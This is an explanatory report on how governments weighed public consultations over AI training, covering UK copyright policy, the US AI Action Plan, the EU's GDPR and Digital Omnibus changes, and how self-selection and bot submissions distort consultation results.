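The UK government preferred a copyright exception with an opt-out. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026), it wanted to balance the interests of rights holders and developers. Developers would no longer have to negotiate over every work, and rights holders who objected could opt out. The exception would also have aligned British rules with those of the EU, which had adopted a similar exception in 2019. The government had already concluded that leaving the law unchanged would not achieve its aims.

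### Who answered

The UK government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through its online survey and 1,410 by email. The percentages in the table count only the online answers and come from *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a progress statement made to Parliament that December. The government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added the preferences officials could find in the emails. With those included, support for licences in all cases fell to 81%, support for no change rose to 10%, and support for the opt-out stayed at 3%.

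In December, the government had written that the emails generally reflected the same sentiments as the online answers. The later figures suggest that the two differed more than this implied. If both sets of percentages cover all respondents, only about three in ten emails favoured licences in all cases, about as many favoured no change, and roughly a third expressed no preference.

This matters less than it might seem, because the two most popular options barely differ on copyright itself. Many respondents who chose to require licences in all cases thought the law already required them. They mainly wanted developers to disclose what they had used, so that they could enforce their existing rights. About 95% of online respondents chose one of the two options that would not create a new copyright exception.

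By contrast, most respondents from the technology sector, including AI developers, favoured either the opt-out or the broad exception. The progress statement gives no percentages by sector, so readers cannot measure this gap as precisely as the one in the European Commission's liability figures.

Much of the response from creators was organised. More than 3,000 submissions, which the government described as just under a third of the total, used template letters or survey answers that interested organisations had circulated. Musicians also released an album of silent recordings from empty studios. Its 12 track titles together read, "The British Government Must Not Legalise Music Theft To Benefit AI Companies," according to IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025). The album's organiser, the composer Ed Newton-Rex, had resigned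 from the developer Stability AI over its position on copyright. A count produced partly by a campaign may be a poor measure of public opinion, but it does show how strongly an affected group objects.

Creators' interests also differ from one another. The Independent Publishers' Guild told the government that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it. The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents writers, illustrators and photographers among others, said that few deals had benefited individual creators and that any payments would be very small. A law that increases licensing could therefore greatly help a large publisher while doing little for an illustrator.

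### How officials handled the submissions

After the consultation closed, the government promised that a person would read every response without AI or other automated tools. This was a sensible precaution, because many respondents were accusing developers of using their work to build such tools. The Intellectual Property Office assembled about eighty policy officials and analysts to read the responses.

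For each question, they listed the themes and noted whether respondents were positive or negative about them. They recorded more complicated proposals separately and checked that different readers interpreted responses consistently. They also looked for views that tended to appear together, such as support for licensing and support for transparency. The government counted each template response as a separate submission but disclosed how many there were.

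This approach revealed ideas that were not among the four options. The most popular was a narrower exception for particular uses, such as scientific research. Several respondents distinguished between AI that analyses information, such as to find new medicines, and AI that generates songs or pictures that compete with the originals. A smaller number proposed a levy, under which developers could use works without permission but would have to pay into a fund for creators.

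Ministers held round tables with the creative, media and AI sectors in July and September 2025. Officials then set up four working groups, with more than 50 members in total, on technical controls, transparency, licensing and wider support for creators. The groups first met between 24 November and 4 December, nine months after the consultation closed.

By then, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the government to publish a report and an economic assessment of all four options before 18 March 2026. This requirement was a compromise with the House of Lords, which had tried to insert copyright provisions into the bill.

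### Why the compromise pleased neither side

Creators argued that opting out would be impractical. A photographer can tell web crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, to stay away from their own website, but cannot easily do so on every other site where the picture appears. Blocking a crawler can also remove a page from search results and reduce sales. Some objected even to an opt-out system that worked perfectly. The music industry body UK Music said that consent "must be obtained, never assumed".

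Several developers of large models opposed the opt-out for nearly the opposite reason. They thought opting out could be made easy, and that so many rights holders would then do it that the exception would achieve little. OpenAI also feared that before each training run it would have to check for newly reserved rights and remove the works concerned.

These objections depend on opposite predictions about how many works rights holders would withdraw. In its March report, the UK government said that if many opted out, developers would still need licences for much of what they wanted, and little would change. If few did, the result would resemble the broad exception, and creators trying to sell licences would be "competing with free". The government had no reliable estimate of which was more likely. The European experience could help produce one, but UK Music's objection about consent would remain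 whatever the estimate.

Developers also disagreed about what they wanted instead. Google supported a modified opt-out alongside a separate exception for research. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Startup Coalition argued for the broad exception. The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, feared that the alternatives would entrench the advantage of the "tech giants". A large developer can train its models in the United States, but a small British one may not be able to afford the legal advice. TechUK, the sector's trade association, said some of its members saw the opt-out as the minimum needed to keep Britain competitive. Adobe, which sells software to creative professionals, acknowledged that the broad exception would attract developers most but asked the government to address creators' concerns.

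Both sides also pointed to the United States, where the law permits "fair use" of protected works without permission. Courts there judge each case on factors such as the effect on the market for the original. Many developers wanted Britain to copy this approach because they expected it to permit training. Some rights holders preferred it to the opt-out because they expected American judges to interpret it narrowly. More than 70 American copyright cases about AI had reportedly begun by March 2026, and the rulings will determine which side was right about fair use.

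### The decision in March 2026

On 18 March 2026, the government announced that the opt-out was no longer its preferred option, but it did not choose another. It cited the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in the AI sector and in other countries.

Gaps in the evidence are a good reason to postpone a law, but they do not fully explain why the government changed its mind, because it had chosen the opt-out in December 2024 without solid evidence of its effects. The opposition must therefore have mattered a great deal. But the government learned more from the submissions than how many people were angry. Important groups on each side explained why the opt-out, which the government had presented as a compromise, would fail them.

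The government also declined to make the main legal changes under the option that 88% had supported. Under a strict version of that option, companies offering AI models in Britain would have to show that they had followed British copyright rules, even if they trained the models elsewhere. The government worried that some developers would delay their models, remove features or leave the market. That would affect British start-ups that build on foreign models and everyone who uses the resulting products.

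Those people had hardly taken part in the consultation. Researchers and museums had replied as users of AI, but the government acknowledged that such responses might not reflect the full range of sectors using it. A ministry can properly take account of people who did not respond, but because it could attribute almost any wish to them, it needs evidence of how a policy would affect them.

On narrower questions, the majority had mixed success. Over 90% of respondents to the transparency question wanted developers to disclose the sources of their training material. Technology companies also supported transparency, but at a general level and without legislation. The government sided with the companies for the time being and proposed to develop best practice. But it agreed with most respondents that Britain should stop granting copyright to works created entirely by AI. It had found no evidence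 that this protection, which dates from 1988, was still valuable.

### What the economic assessment could settle

The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the impact assessment that Parliament demanded, does not recommend an option or put a monetary value on any option's costs or benefits. It includes large monetary figures, but they have little bearing on the choice between options.

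The creative industries added £146 billion to the British economy in 2024, compared with about £12 billion from the AI sector. These figures overlap, because about £62 billion of the creative total came from software and computer services, a category that includes AI developers. Without that category, the creative industries added about £84 billion, seven times as much as the AI sector. The assessment also cites an estimate that the use of AI throughout the economy could add £55–140 billion in 2030, but most of that benefit might arrive whatever Britain does about copyright.

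To choose between the options, the government needed to know how much each would change. It could only describe the likely direction:

- With no change, the licensing market would probably grow, but copyright would continue to discourage companies from training large models in Britain.
- Licences in all cases might increase payments to rights holders, at the risk of slower access to foreign AI.
- The broad exception would help the AI sector most and could weaken the incentive to invest in creative work.
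- The opt-out would make Britain somewhat more attractive to developers than it is now, with uncertain effects on creators.

Even for developers, the benefit of a more permissive copyright law is doubtful. The government knew of no company training a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems) in a British data centre. Changing the law might not bring such companies to Britain, because they also consider energy prices and computing facilities when choosing a location.

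Developers hold some of the missing evidence. In one survey of artists, 22% said they had identified AI training on their work and 63% were unsure. The government listed this lack of information as a market failure, because rights holders who do not know who has used their work cannot enforce their rights or judge what the work is worth. The terms of many licensing deals are also private. By waiting for better evidence without requiring disclosure, the government left part of the problem in place, and such a delay hurts one side more than the other.

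### Since the report

The promised work has moved slowly. In July 2026 Britain appointed its first Cabinet-level AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, which World IP Review reported under the headline *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister*. In August the government replied to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a legal duty to disclose training data and had gathered more than 10,000 signatures. The government offered to look at best practice as part of a review of creators' control over their work.

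On 13 October, Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for culture and media, asked which minister was now in charge of AI and copyright. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when the government would launch a consultation it had planned for that summer on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance.

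The courts the government was waiting for have not settled the matter either. In 2025 the photo agency Getty Images largely lost a case against Stability AI, after the High Court found no evidence that the developer's image model contained copies of Getty's pictures. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The outcome will leave some issues open, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates. An adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini assistant reproduces copyrighted material, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

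Australia has moved in the opposite direction from Britain. Its government ruled out a data mining exception in October 2025, but a year later IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) described a leaked plan for an exemption with an opt-out.

### The United States asks a broader question

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited ideas for an AI Action Plan, a national strategy that President Trump had ordered the month before. It accepted comments until 15 March and published 10,068 of them in April. The request was about AI policy in general, so respondents chose which subjects to raise.

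For *The People Have Spoken* (2025), a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka sorted the comments with a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They instructed it to identify each sender, put them in one of three groups and assign up to two of six outlooks, such as "accelerationist" or "public interest AI". Its labels matched those from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for about 99% of the groups and 85% of the outlooks. This suggests the labels are consistent, but both models could have made the same mistakes. The researchers also corrected a few errors by hand and closely read 45 submissions from organisations.

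The researchers discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or vague, including one that called AI a "huckster scam". Such comments do little to help policymakers, but removing them makes the public look slightly less hostile. This left 16 submissions from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from what the researchers call civil society.

That last label can mislead because it covers not only individuals, charities and universities but also PepsiCo, JPMorgan Chase and every trade association, including those that represent technology companies. Most of the group were still individuals. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, separately counted only 755 comments from organisations and academics in the whole collection.

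Carvão and colleagues found that companies emphasised American leadership, infrastructure and light regulation, while civil society organisations emphasised fairness, accountability and legal remedies for people harmed by AI. The two sides disagreed most clearly about state laws. Google, Meta and several investors wanted federal rules to override them, whereas civil society groups tended to welcome local experiments. Companies usually used "safety" to mean technical reliability, while civil society groups also used it to mean protection from discrimination and surveillance.

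Developers were also divided here. Anthropic wanted the government to require tests for capabilities that threaten national security, and to restrict exports of certain model weights. Meta opposed export controls on openly available models, arguing that they would help China. Microsoft and IBM said wider use of AI depended on public trust, and favoured voluntary standards. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to punish actual misuse rather than burden developers with rules based on speculation.

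The study's five main themes do not include copyright, although the IAPP reports that nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals raised it. The method probably explains the omission. The researchers took the six outlooks from their earlier work on AI governance, and none is specifically about copyright. None of the 45 comments they read closely came from an individual. They did notice 463 comments that fitted only one outlook, and described many of these as accusations of theft against developers. A government that relied on the summary could still miss the subject that most people had written about.

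### What the Action Plan included

The White House published its plan on 23 July 2025, and the IAPP compared it with the 755 submissions from organisations and academics. Reading the IAPP's analysis alongside the requests that Carvão and colleagues describe shows which requests the plan met.

| Request | Who made it | Result in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| More energy and data centres | Large developers and many other organisations | Investment in the grid and faster permits |
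| AI education and training | Companies and universities | Included |
| Federal rules that override state AI laws | Google, Meta, OpenAI and venture capital firms | Agencies may limit some funding for states whose AI rules they consider obstructive |
| Protection against copyright infringement in training | Nearly all individuals and numerous organisations | Not mentioned |
| A national privacy law | Many organisations | Not mentioned |
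| Safeguards for high-risk uses | Many organisations, including some that favoured faster development | No specific safeguards |

Industry did better than creators and civil rights groups, but the comments may not have been the reason. The president's order in January had already set the goal of removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and companies had good reason to frame their requests in those terms. The White House also included action against "woke AI" in the plan, though few organisations had asked for it, and issued a binding order on it the same day. Another order that day sped up permits for data centres, which gave legal force to one of the industry's main requests, although the plan itself was advisory.

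The written plan did not address copyright, which left the dispute to the courts. In his speech, the president argued that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation, a view that some commenters shared. Because the White House had only requested information, it had no legal duty to tell thousands of creators why it had left out their main concern. The British government had to publish its reasons only because Parliament forced it to.

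## How have data protection rules been settled when companies and individuals disagree?

Most people whose words are in AI training data have nothing to license, unlike a photographer who can point to a picture she owns. They wrote a forum post or a restaurant review years ago, and if they object to its use, they have to rely on data protection law.

The EU's main data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, even information that the person published. An organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which the law calls a controller, needs one of six legal grounds, of which consent is the best known. A developer that copies billions of web pages cannot ask everyone who appears on them, so it normally relies on legitimate interest, in Article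 6(1)(f). This ground allows the controller to use data without consent unless the person's interests and rights outweigh the controller's interest.

### A forum post from 2012

Suppose a developer copies a public forum to train a chatbot. One post, from 2012, is by a woman who gave her real name and asked how others had found work after redundancy. The developer has to go through three steps:

1. **Purpose.** It names the interest it is pursuing, which must be lawful and reasonably specific but can be commercial. Building a chatbot to sell to businesses would do. "Advancing innovation" probably would not.
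2. **Necessity.** It asks whether it could achieve the same thing less intrusively, for instance by buying licensed text or removing names before training.
3. **Balancing.** It weighs its interest against the effect on the people in the data. What they could reasonably expect matters here, as do any safeguards and whether some of them are children.

A developer that fails any step cannot use this ground. If it passes them all, the woman can still object under Article 21 based on her own situation, and the developer must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds to continue.

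Two honest people can apply this test and reach opposite results. The developer thinks about the whole collection, in which one post hardly matters and the benefit goes to every future user, while the woman thinks about her own post, which a future employer might get the chatbot to repeat. She can fairly say that her post isn't necessary because the model would work just as well without it, and the developer can fairly answer that this is true of any single post but not of all of them together. They also disagree about what "public" meant, since she expected other people on the forum to read her question in 2012 and the developer points out that anyone could.

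The developer also does the initial weighing itself, and the woman probably never learns that it happened. An authority or a court may check the result later, but only if somebody complains or the authority decides to investigate.

### Nearly 4,000 amendments

Companies and privacy campaigners fought over this test long before chatbots were widely used. After the European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, members of the European Parliament put forward 3,999 amendments.

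In early 2013 the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems, working with German journalists and programmers, launched LobbyPlag, a website that compared proposed amendments to the EU's draft General Data Protection Regulation with lobbyists' position papers. It showed that some members of the European Parliament had copied passages almost word for word from organisations including Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU. The copying is good evidence of who had access to the drafting but weaker evidence of influence, since members tend to copy from people they already agree with, and digital rights groups supplied wording too.

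Much of the copied text did not make it into the law. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance changed the mood in the summer of 2013, and in March 2014 the Parliament adopted a fairly protective version by 621 votes to 10. The governments then softened parts of it. The final law of April 2016 was a mixture:

| Issue | Earlier position | Final GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, as a share of worldwide turnover | Commission 2%, Parliament 5% | 4% |
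| Consent | Commission wanted it to be explicit in every case | Explicit mainly for sensitive data, otherwise "unambiguous" |
| Time to report a data breach to the authority | Commission 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Objecting to a use based on legitimate interest | Parliament wanted no reasons required | The person gives reasons, and the controller must then show compelling grounds |

Legitimate interest remained a broad legal ground for processing data, open to commercial uses, and the preamble mentions direct marketing as a possible example. The legislators postponed this argument by agreeing on a standard that both sides could accept and leaving authorities and courts to work out what it required.

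GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* also revives the counting of amendments. It scores more than 1,000 amendments that members have proposed to the GDPR changes now under discussion, by whether they strengthen or weaken privacy. The Greens get +17 and the Socialists +12. Such scores give a rough idea of where each group stands, but they give trivial and drastic amendments equal weight.

### What the UK authority changed its mind about

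In January 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's independent data protection authority, opened the first of five consultations on generative AI. They covered the legal ground for scraping the web, how specific a developer's purpose must be, accuracy, people's rights over their data, and who is responsible when one company builds a model and another uses it. The ICO heard from 22 members of the public and 192 organisations, with creative industries, trade bodies, technology firms and law firms prominent among the latter. It published its response that December.

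The sharpest disagreement was over necessity. Developers said they could not get enough text any other way. Creative businesses, many of which were also about to answer the government's copyright consultation, said developers could buy licences.

The ICO at first broadly accepted that most generative AI training needed large-scale scraping. It changed its position after respondents gave evidence of other ways to collect data, such as publishers who gather personal data directly from people and license it openly. It now expected each developer to demonstrate why scraping was necessary. It also became firmer on balancing, the third step. A developer that tells people too little is likely to fail this step, because people cannot exercise their rights over something they do not know about.

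Some developers argued that they could not find an individual in their training data and so could not be expected to act on requests from people exercising their data rights. The ICO replied that each developer has to justify this claim for its own case, and should design its systems so that people can use their rights. The ICO did not change its positions on accuracy, responsibility and purpose. It also still held that legitimate interest can be a lawful ground for training on scraped data, which was the view that mattered most to developers, and that the other grounds were unlikely to be available.

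The creative industries changed the ICO's position because they had evidence relevant to a legal test. If ten times as many respondents had written in only to say that scraping was theft, the ICO would have had little to act on. Nor could it grant developers an exemption, because it cannot change the statute it applies. But the evidence came from businesses with licences to sell. A licence pays a publisher or a forum's owner, while the woman who asked about redundancy might get a notice but no money.

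### The bargain in Article 88c

The European Commission tried to settle the matter by legislation. Its digital package of 19 November 2025 included the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other data laws and is still under negotiation. A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act and has moved much faster. The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave its final approval in June. The changes took effect in July.

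Its most disputed clause is Article 88c. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a working document from May, reproduces the Commission's wording. Where a controller needs personal data to develop or operate an AI system or model, the use "may be pursued for legitimate interests", where appropriate, unless another law requires consent or the person's rights prevail. In return, the developer would have to limit the data it selects, be more open about what it does, and give people an unconditional right to object. The woman on the forum would no longer have to give reasons, which is roughly what the Parliament had wanted in 2014. (The clause also tells developers to protect against "non-disclosure" of data left in a model. Presumably it means disclosure.)

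The clause mostly settles the first of the three steps, since AI development would count as a legitimate purpose. A developer would still have to pass the necessity and balancing steps, which is why ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* concludes that the clause "clarifies, but it does not transform". The law firm Linklaters reads it as somewhat stronger, so that legitimate interest is presumed to apply unless the person's rights override it. Much would depend on whether authorities treated the clause as a starting point or as a strong hint that the processing is lawful.

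Two other changes could matter as much. If the woman had mentioned that she was being treated for depression, her post would contain health data. The GDPR bans the use of health data and other "special categories" of data unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of those exceptions. A developer scraping the web will inevitably collect some of this data. The Commission proposed an exception for AI that would require developers to try to avoid such data and remove any they find. If removal would take disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model, they would at least have to keep the data out of the model's answers.

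The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for an organisation with no realistic means of identifying the person. The law would then not apply to that organisation's use of the information, so no balancing would take place.

### How the two sides responded

Business reaction was mixed but generally positive, according to Linklaters. *Digital omnibus* (2026), from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, welcomed the proposal as a first step but considered it "largely an administrative clean-up". *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, considered Article 88c a gain because it would remove legal uncertainty that has held back European developers. It also found the drafting loose, because the article left the "operation" of AI undefined and countries could bring back a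 consent requirement.

Trade unions, consumer organisations and digital rights groups were hostile to the package. The civil liberties group Liberties argues in *Digital Omnibus Moves Forward, Trampling Fundamental Rights* (Naranjo and Day, 2026) that lawmakers created the legitimate interest legal basis for low-risk situations, and that AI companies would use it to take intimate photos, private documents and chat histories without permission. Schrems called the package the biggest attack on Europeans' digital rights in years.

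Even the unconditional right to object, the main thing individuals would gain, would protect them less than it seems to. ZTFR points out that there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a model after training. The woman would therefore have to object before training, to a developer she may never have heard of.

People had little chance to raise any of this beforehand. The Commission ran a four-week call for evidence in September and October 2025. The call covered data laws, cookies, cybersecurity reporting, the AI Act and digital identity, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Someone worried about old forum posts could easily have missed that the GDPR's rules on AI training were at stake. The Commission also did not carry out a full impact assessment (Turki, 2026, *Digitaler Omnibus*), so there is no official estimate of what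 developers would gain or individuals would lose.

### Out in May, back in October

The two EU data protection bodies gave a joint opinion on 10 February 2026. These are the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. They opposed letting the Commission specify when disguised data stops being personal, but Agence Europe (2026) reports that they supported Article 88c, provided that the law included safeguards.

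The member states in the Council initially went further than the data protection bodies. Their first draft dropped the new definition of personal data. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, welcomed that change. Latvia objected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) that the GDPR is supposed to apply equally to every technology and that special rules for AI would undermine this. In April a second draft explicitly rejected Article 88c.

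The draft of 21 May moved what was left of the article into a recital, an explanatory passage at the front of an EU law that can guide interpretation but does not bind in the same way. Under this recital, AI development "may be regarded as" serving a legitimate interest. The draft also dropped the unconditional right to object. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, observes that the draft had removed both the clearer legal ground for developers and the stronger right that individuals were supposed to get in return.

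The Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Digital Omnibus had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. On 24 June a joint industry statement, FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), urged the Council to take its time and not sacrifice competitiveness for speed. The Council already had a proposed negotiating mandate but did not agree on one in June, and Ireland took over the presidency on 1 July.

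The clause then returned. By September, Schrems was warning of a data "land grab" in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026). On 21 October, the Council agreed a position that included a new Article 88bis. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the clearest account of this article, which would be binding and would again let developers rely on legitimate interest. Developers would still have to meet the balancing test, because it is part of Article 6(1)(f).

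| | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, May 2026 | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI | Binding article | Recital only | Binding article |
| Right to object | Unconditional | Ordinary Article 21 right | Ordinary Article 21 right |
| Health and other sensitive data | Exception for AI | Narrower exception, for incidental data only | Exception for incidental data only |
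| Definition of personal data | Narrower | Unchanged | Unchanged, but pseudonymised data can fall outside the law for a recipient unable to identify anyone |

In October, developers got their half of the original bargain back and individuals did not. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the campaign group that Schrems leads, makes essentially this complaint, and correctly notes that the Council's safeguards refer to duties in Articles 21 and 24 of the GDPR that would apply anyway. Its claim that AI uses would become automatically lawful goes too far, since the necessity and balancing steps would still apply. But a developer would no doubt cite the new article whenever an authority questioned how it had balanced the interests involved.

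The group also says that Germany supported the change. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany's reported objections concerned cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, so it may well have been content with the AI clause.

The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and it can't start negotiating a final text with the Council until then. A joint draft that its two lead committees published in June largely preserved the GDPR safeguards proposed by the civil liberties side, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But in early October, Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, still found the political camps far apart. In May, Naranjo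 and Day had expected the Council to defend the GDPR and the Parliament to weaken it. By October, that prediction looked doubtful, which is a reason not to assume that any institution will always side with the public.

### The limits on a trade

When the Commission considered liability rules, it could accept less compensation for injured people in exchange for lower costs to companies, and nobody had a strong legal argument against it. It has less freedom to make such trade-offs in data protection, because Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to the protection of their personal data. A law that limits this right must be proportionate and leave its essence intact, however many governments, companies or citizens support the law. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down an entire directive on storing phone and internet records as disproportionate, although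 the Parliament and the governments had both adopted it.

Individuals do not always win. The right to data protection is not absolute, the Charter also protects the freedom to run a business, and lawmakers created the legitimate interest test to let companies sometimes use data without consent. The Charter protects copyright too, but creators have no equivalent of Article 8's third paragraph, which requires an independent authority to check that organisations follow data protection rules. Ministers cannot order that authority to approve a developer's balancing test on economic grounds.

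Barczentewicz thinks that these authorities already have too much power. The think tank he writes for, the International Center for Law & Economics, had supported both Article 88c and the Commission's plan to set criteria for pseudonymised data, meaning data with names replaced by codes or other substitutes. The May draft gave that task to the European Data Protection Board, which had asked for the Commission's power to be removed. The Board would in effect help decide the extent of its own jurisdiction. Companies also cannot easily challenge its guidance. The EU's General Court dismissed Meta's case against a Board opinion because the opinion had no binding legal effect, and an appeal is pending.

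That objection is fair, and an authority can be independent of ministers and still be wrong. But it would be odd to let the Commission decide instead, since it proposed the omnibus largely to make Europe more competitive. The May draft included a more modest safeguard, a request that the Board hold a public consultation before issuing its opinion. Courts can still overrule the Board's reading when a real dispute reaches them, but this takes years, and developers have to decide now what to train on.

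### Do privacy rules undervalue what data can do?

CERRE argues that people often want the same thing as developers. A model trained on varied data works better for speakers of small languages and for groups that earlier datasets left out. Removing bias can require information about the people it harms. GDPR compliance costs are largely fixed, so they weigh most on small firms. On this view, current law obstructs harmless uses of data while relying on notices and consent boxes that protect hardly anyone. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla gave the project support or input, though its authors take sole responsibility for the conclusions.

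Consultations probably understate the benefits, because the future users of a better speech recogniser do not know that Article 88c affects them. But the balancing test already allows for benefits. In wording reproduced in the Council's May document, the Commission would have told controllers to consider whether a use helps the individual and society, for instance by detecting discrimination or making a service more accessible. The disagreement is about how much weight these benefits get and who decides.

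CERRE wants the law to distinguish uses where interests coincide from uses where they conflict, but Article 88c covers an accessibility tool and an advertising model in the same words. A narrower provision, tied to particular benefits and risks, would fit CERRE's own argument better.

It is also unclear who would benefit commercially. Schrems' group expects the gains to go to American and Chinese companies that have been collecting data for decades, because most European firms have neither the data nor the capital to compete. CERRE favours the reform in principle but warns that several of the omnibus's measures could strengthen large incumbents. A regulator should take a risk like this seriously when both a supporter and an opponent of the reform identify it, and an impact assessment could have examined it.

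Some harms to individuals are also easy to overlook. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests for a copy of someone's data if the person wanted it for purposes other than data protection. Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work, and a European Trade Union Institute study, reported by Turki, concluded that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. The Council's May draft instead required proof of an "abusive intention", which is safer for drivers.

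The UK has gone further in telling its data protection authority, the ICO, to consider benefits as well as privacy. According to Barczentewicz, the ICO now has a statutory duty to weigh privacy against innovation, competition and the prevention of crime. In May 2026 it advised the government to drop the consent requirement for some low-risk advertising, but to keep it for tracking people across different services. It had analysed the costs and put the idea to citizens' juries, which is a more careful way to relax a rule than the Commission's.

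In 2026 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology took up the wider question of data regulation in the age of AI, issuing a call for evidence. The campaign group Privacy International replied that September, in *PI’s response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* (2026), that developers often can no longer tell what personal data they hold, which makes it hard for people to see, correct or erase it. The group warned against narrowing the definition of personal data, and said that a 2025 change to the rules on automated decisions had shifted the burden from companies to individuals.

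## Do consultation responses show what the public thinks?

The ICO received responses from 22 members of the public on generative AI, and the European Commission from 95 citizens on liability. Even the British copyright consultation drew only about one response for every 6,000 people in the country. Campaigners and ministers still quote such results as public opinion. This treats respondents as if they were the people the rule affects, or even the whole population, though these groups can want different things.

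In October 2023 the UK government consulted on smoking and youth vaping. One question was whether dearer vapes would lead fewer young people to vape. According to the government's response, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), 42% of all respondents said yes and 50% said no. Among those aged 15 to 17, 70% said yes. But people aged 13 to 17 made up less than 1% of the individuals who responded, compared with almost 6% of the population, so the teenagers the policy was about hardly affected the headline figure. (Only 248 of them took part, and they had volunteered too, so the 70% is shaky as well.)

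Many people affected by AI don't know it. A job applicant rejected by screening software may never learn that software was involved, so she won't answer a consultation about it. Which group a regulator needs to hear from depends on the question. Photographers know best whether they could use a copyright opt-out, but a rule that delays new AI tools affects everyone who would use them.

### How an even split becomes 90 to 10

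The main distortion is self-selection. People decide for themselves whether to respond, and those with a lot at stake do so more often.

Suppose a country's million adults are evenly split over a rule that would make developers pay for training data. Many supporters would earn money from the rule, and nine in every thousand supporters respond to the consultation. Most opponents would mildly prefer cheaper AI services, and one in every thousand opponents responds.

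| | Support the rule | Oppose the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Response rate | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Submissions | 4,500 | 500 |
| Share of submissions | 90% | 10% |

The ministry sees overwhelming support that doesn't exist, even though nobody has cheated. More publicity doesn't help if it increases submissions from both sides in the same proportion, because 50,000 submissions would still split 90 to 10. A random sample of 1,000 people would normally come within about three percentage points of the actual level of public support.

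The ratio of support to opposition in the submissions equals the ratio in the population multiplied by the ratio of supporters' to opponents' response rates. In this example that is 1 × 9, but the ministry sees only the product. The same 90–10 result would mean that 82% of the population supported the rule if supporters had been twice as likely to respond as opponents, and 25% if they had been 27 times as likely.

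The 88% support for licences in the British copyright consultation came from people who chose to respond, so support in the whole population could be at almost any level. The figure is better evidence of what creators think, although the creators who responded also selected themselves.

Response rates also depend on who has time to write. Canada allowed 30 days for comments on its AI strategy in October 2025, and Scassa argues in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. Canada allowed two months for its next AI consultation, on transparency, according to the campaign group OpenMedia (2026).

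### Bots and stolen names

Self-selection distorts a result even when every submission is honest, and most submissions to the vaping consultation were not. The Department of Health and Social Care attributed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses (76%) to bots. These responses did not follow the path a person filling in the form would have taken, and many were duplicates that arrived in quick succession from a few internet addresses.

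Two public health researchers, Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, published a study of the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls it the first documented evidence of large-scale bot interference in a formal public health consultation. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), the bots only ticked boxes, and nearly all answered just three questions and opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If the department had counted the bots, 81% of respondents would have seemed to oppose restrictions, when 80% of the remaining respondents were in favour.

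The department left the bots out of its analysis and the ban went ahead, so its checks worked. But Maani and Gilmore could not verify the classification because the department withheld the technical data. They do not know who sent the responses, and their study does not identify the technology used. *The Guardian* blamed AI, but a simple script can tick three boxes. These bots were probably easy to catch, and as Maani told *The Guardian*, "what we can't catch, we don't know about". A language model could also fill in the free-text answers, with different wording each time.

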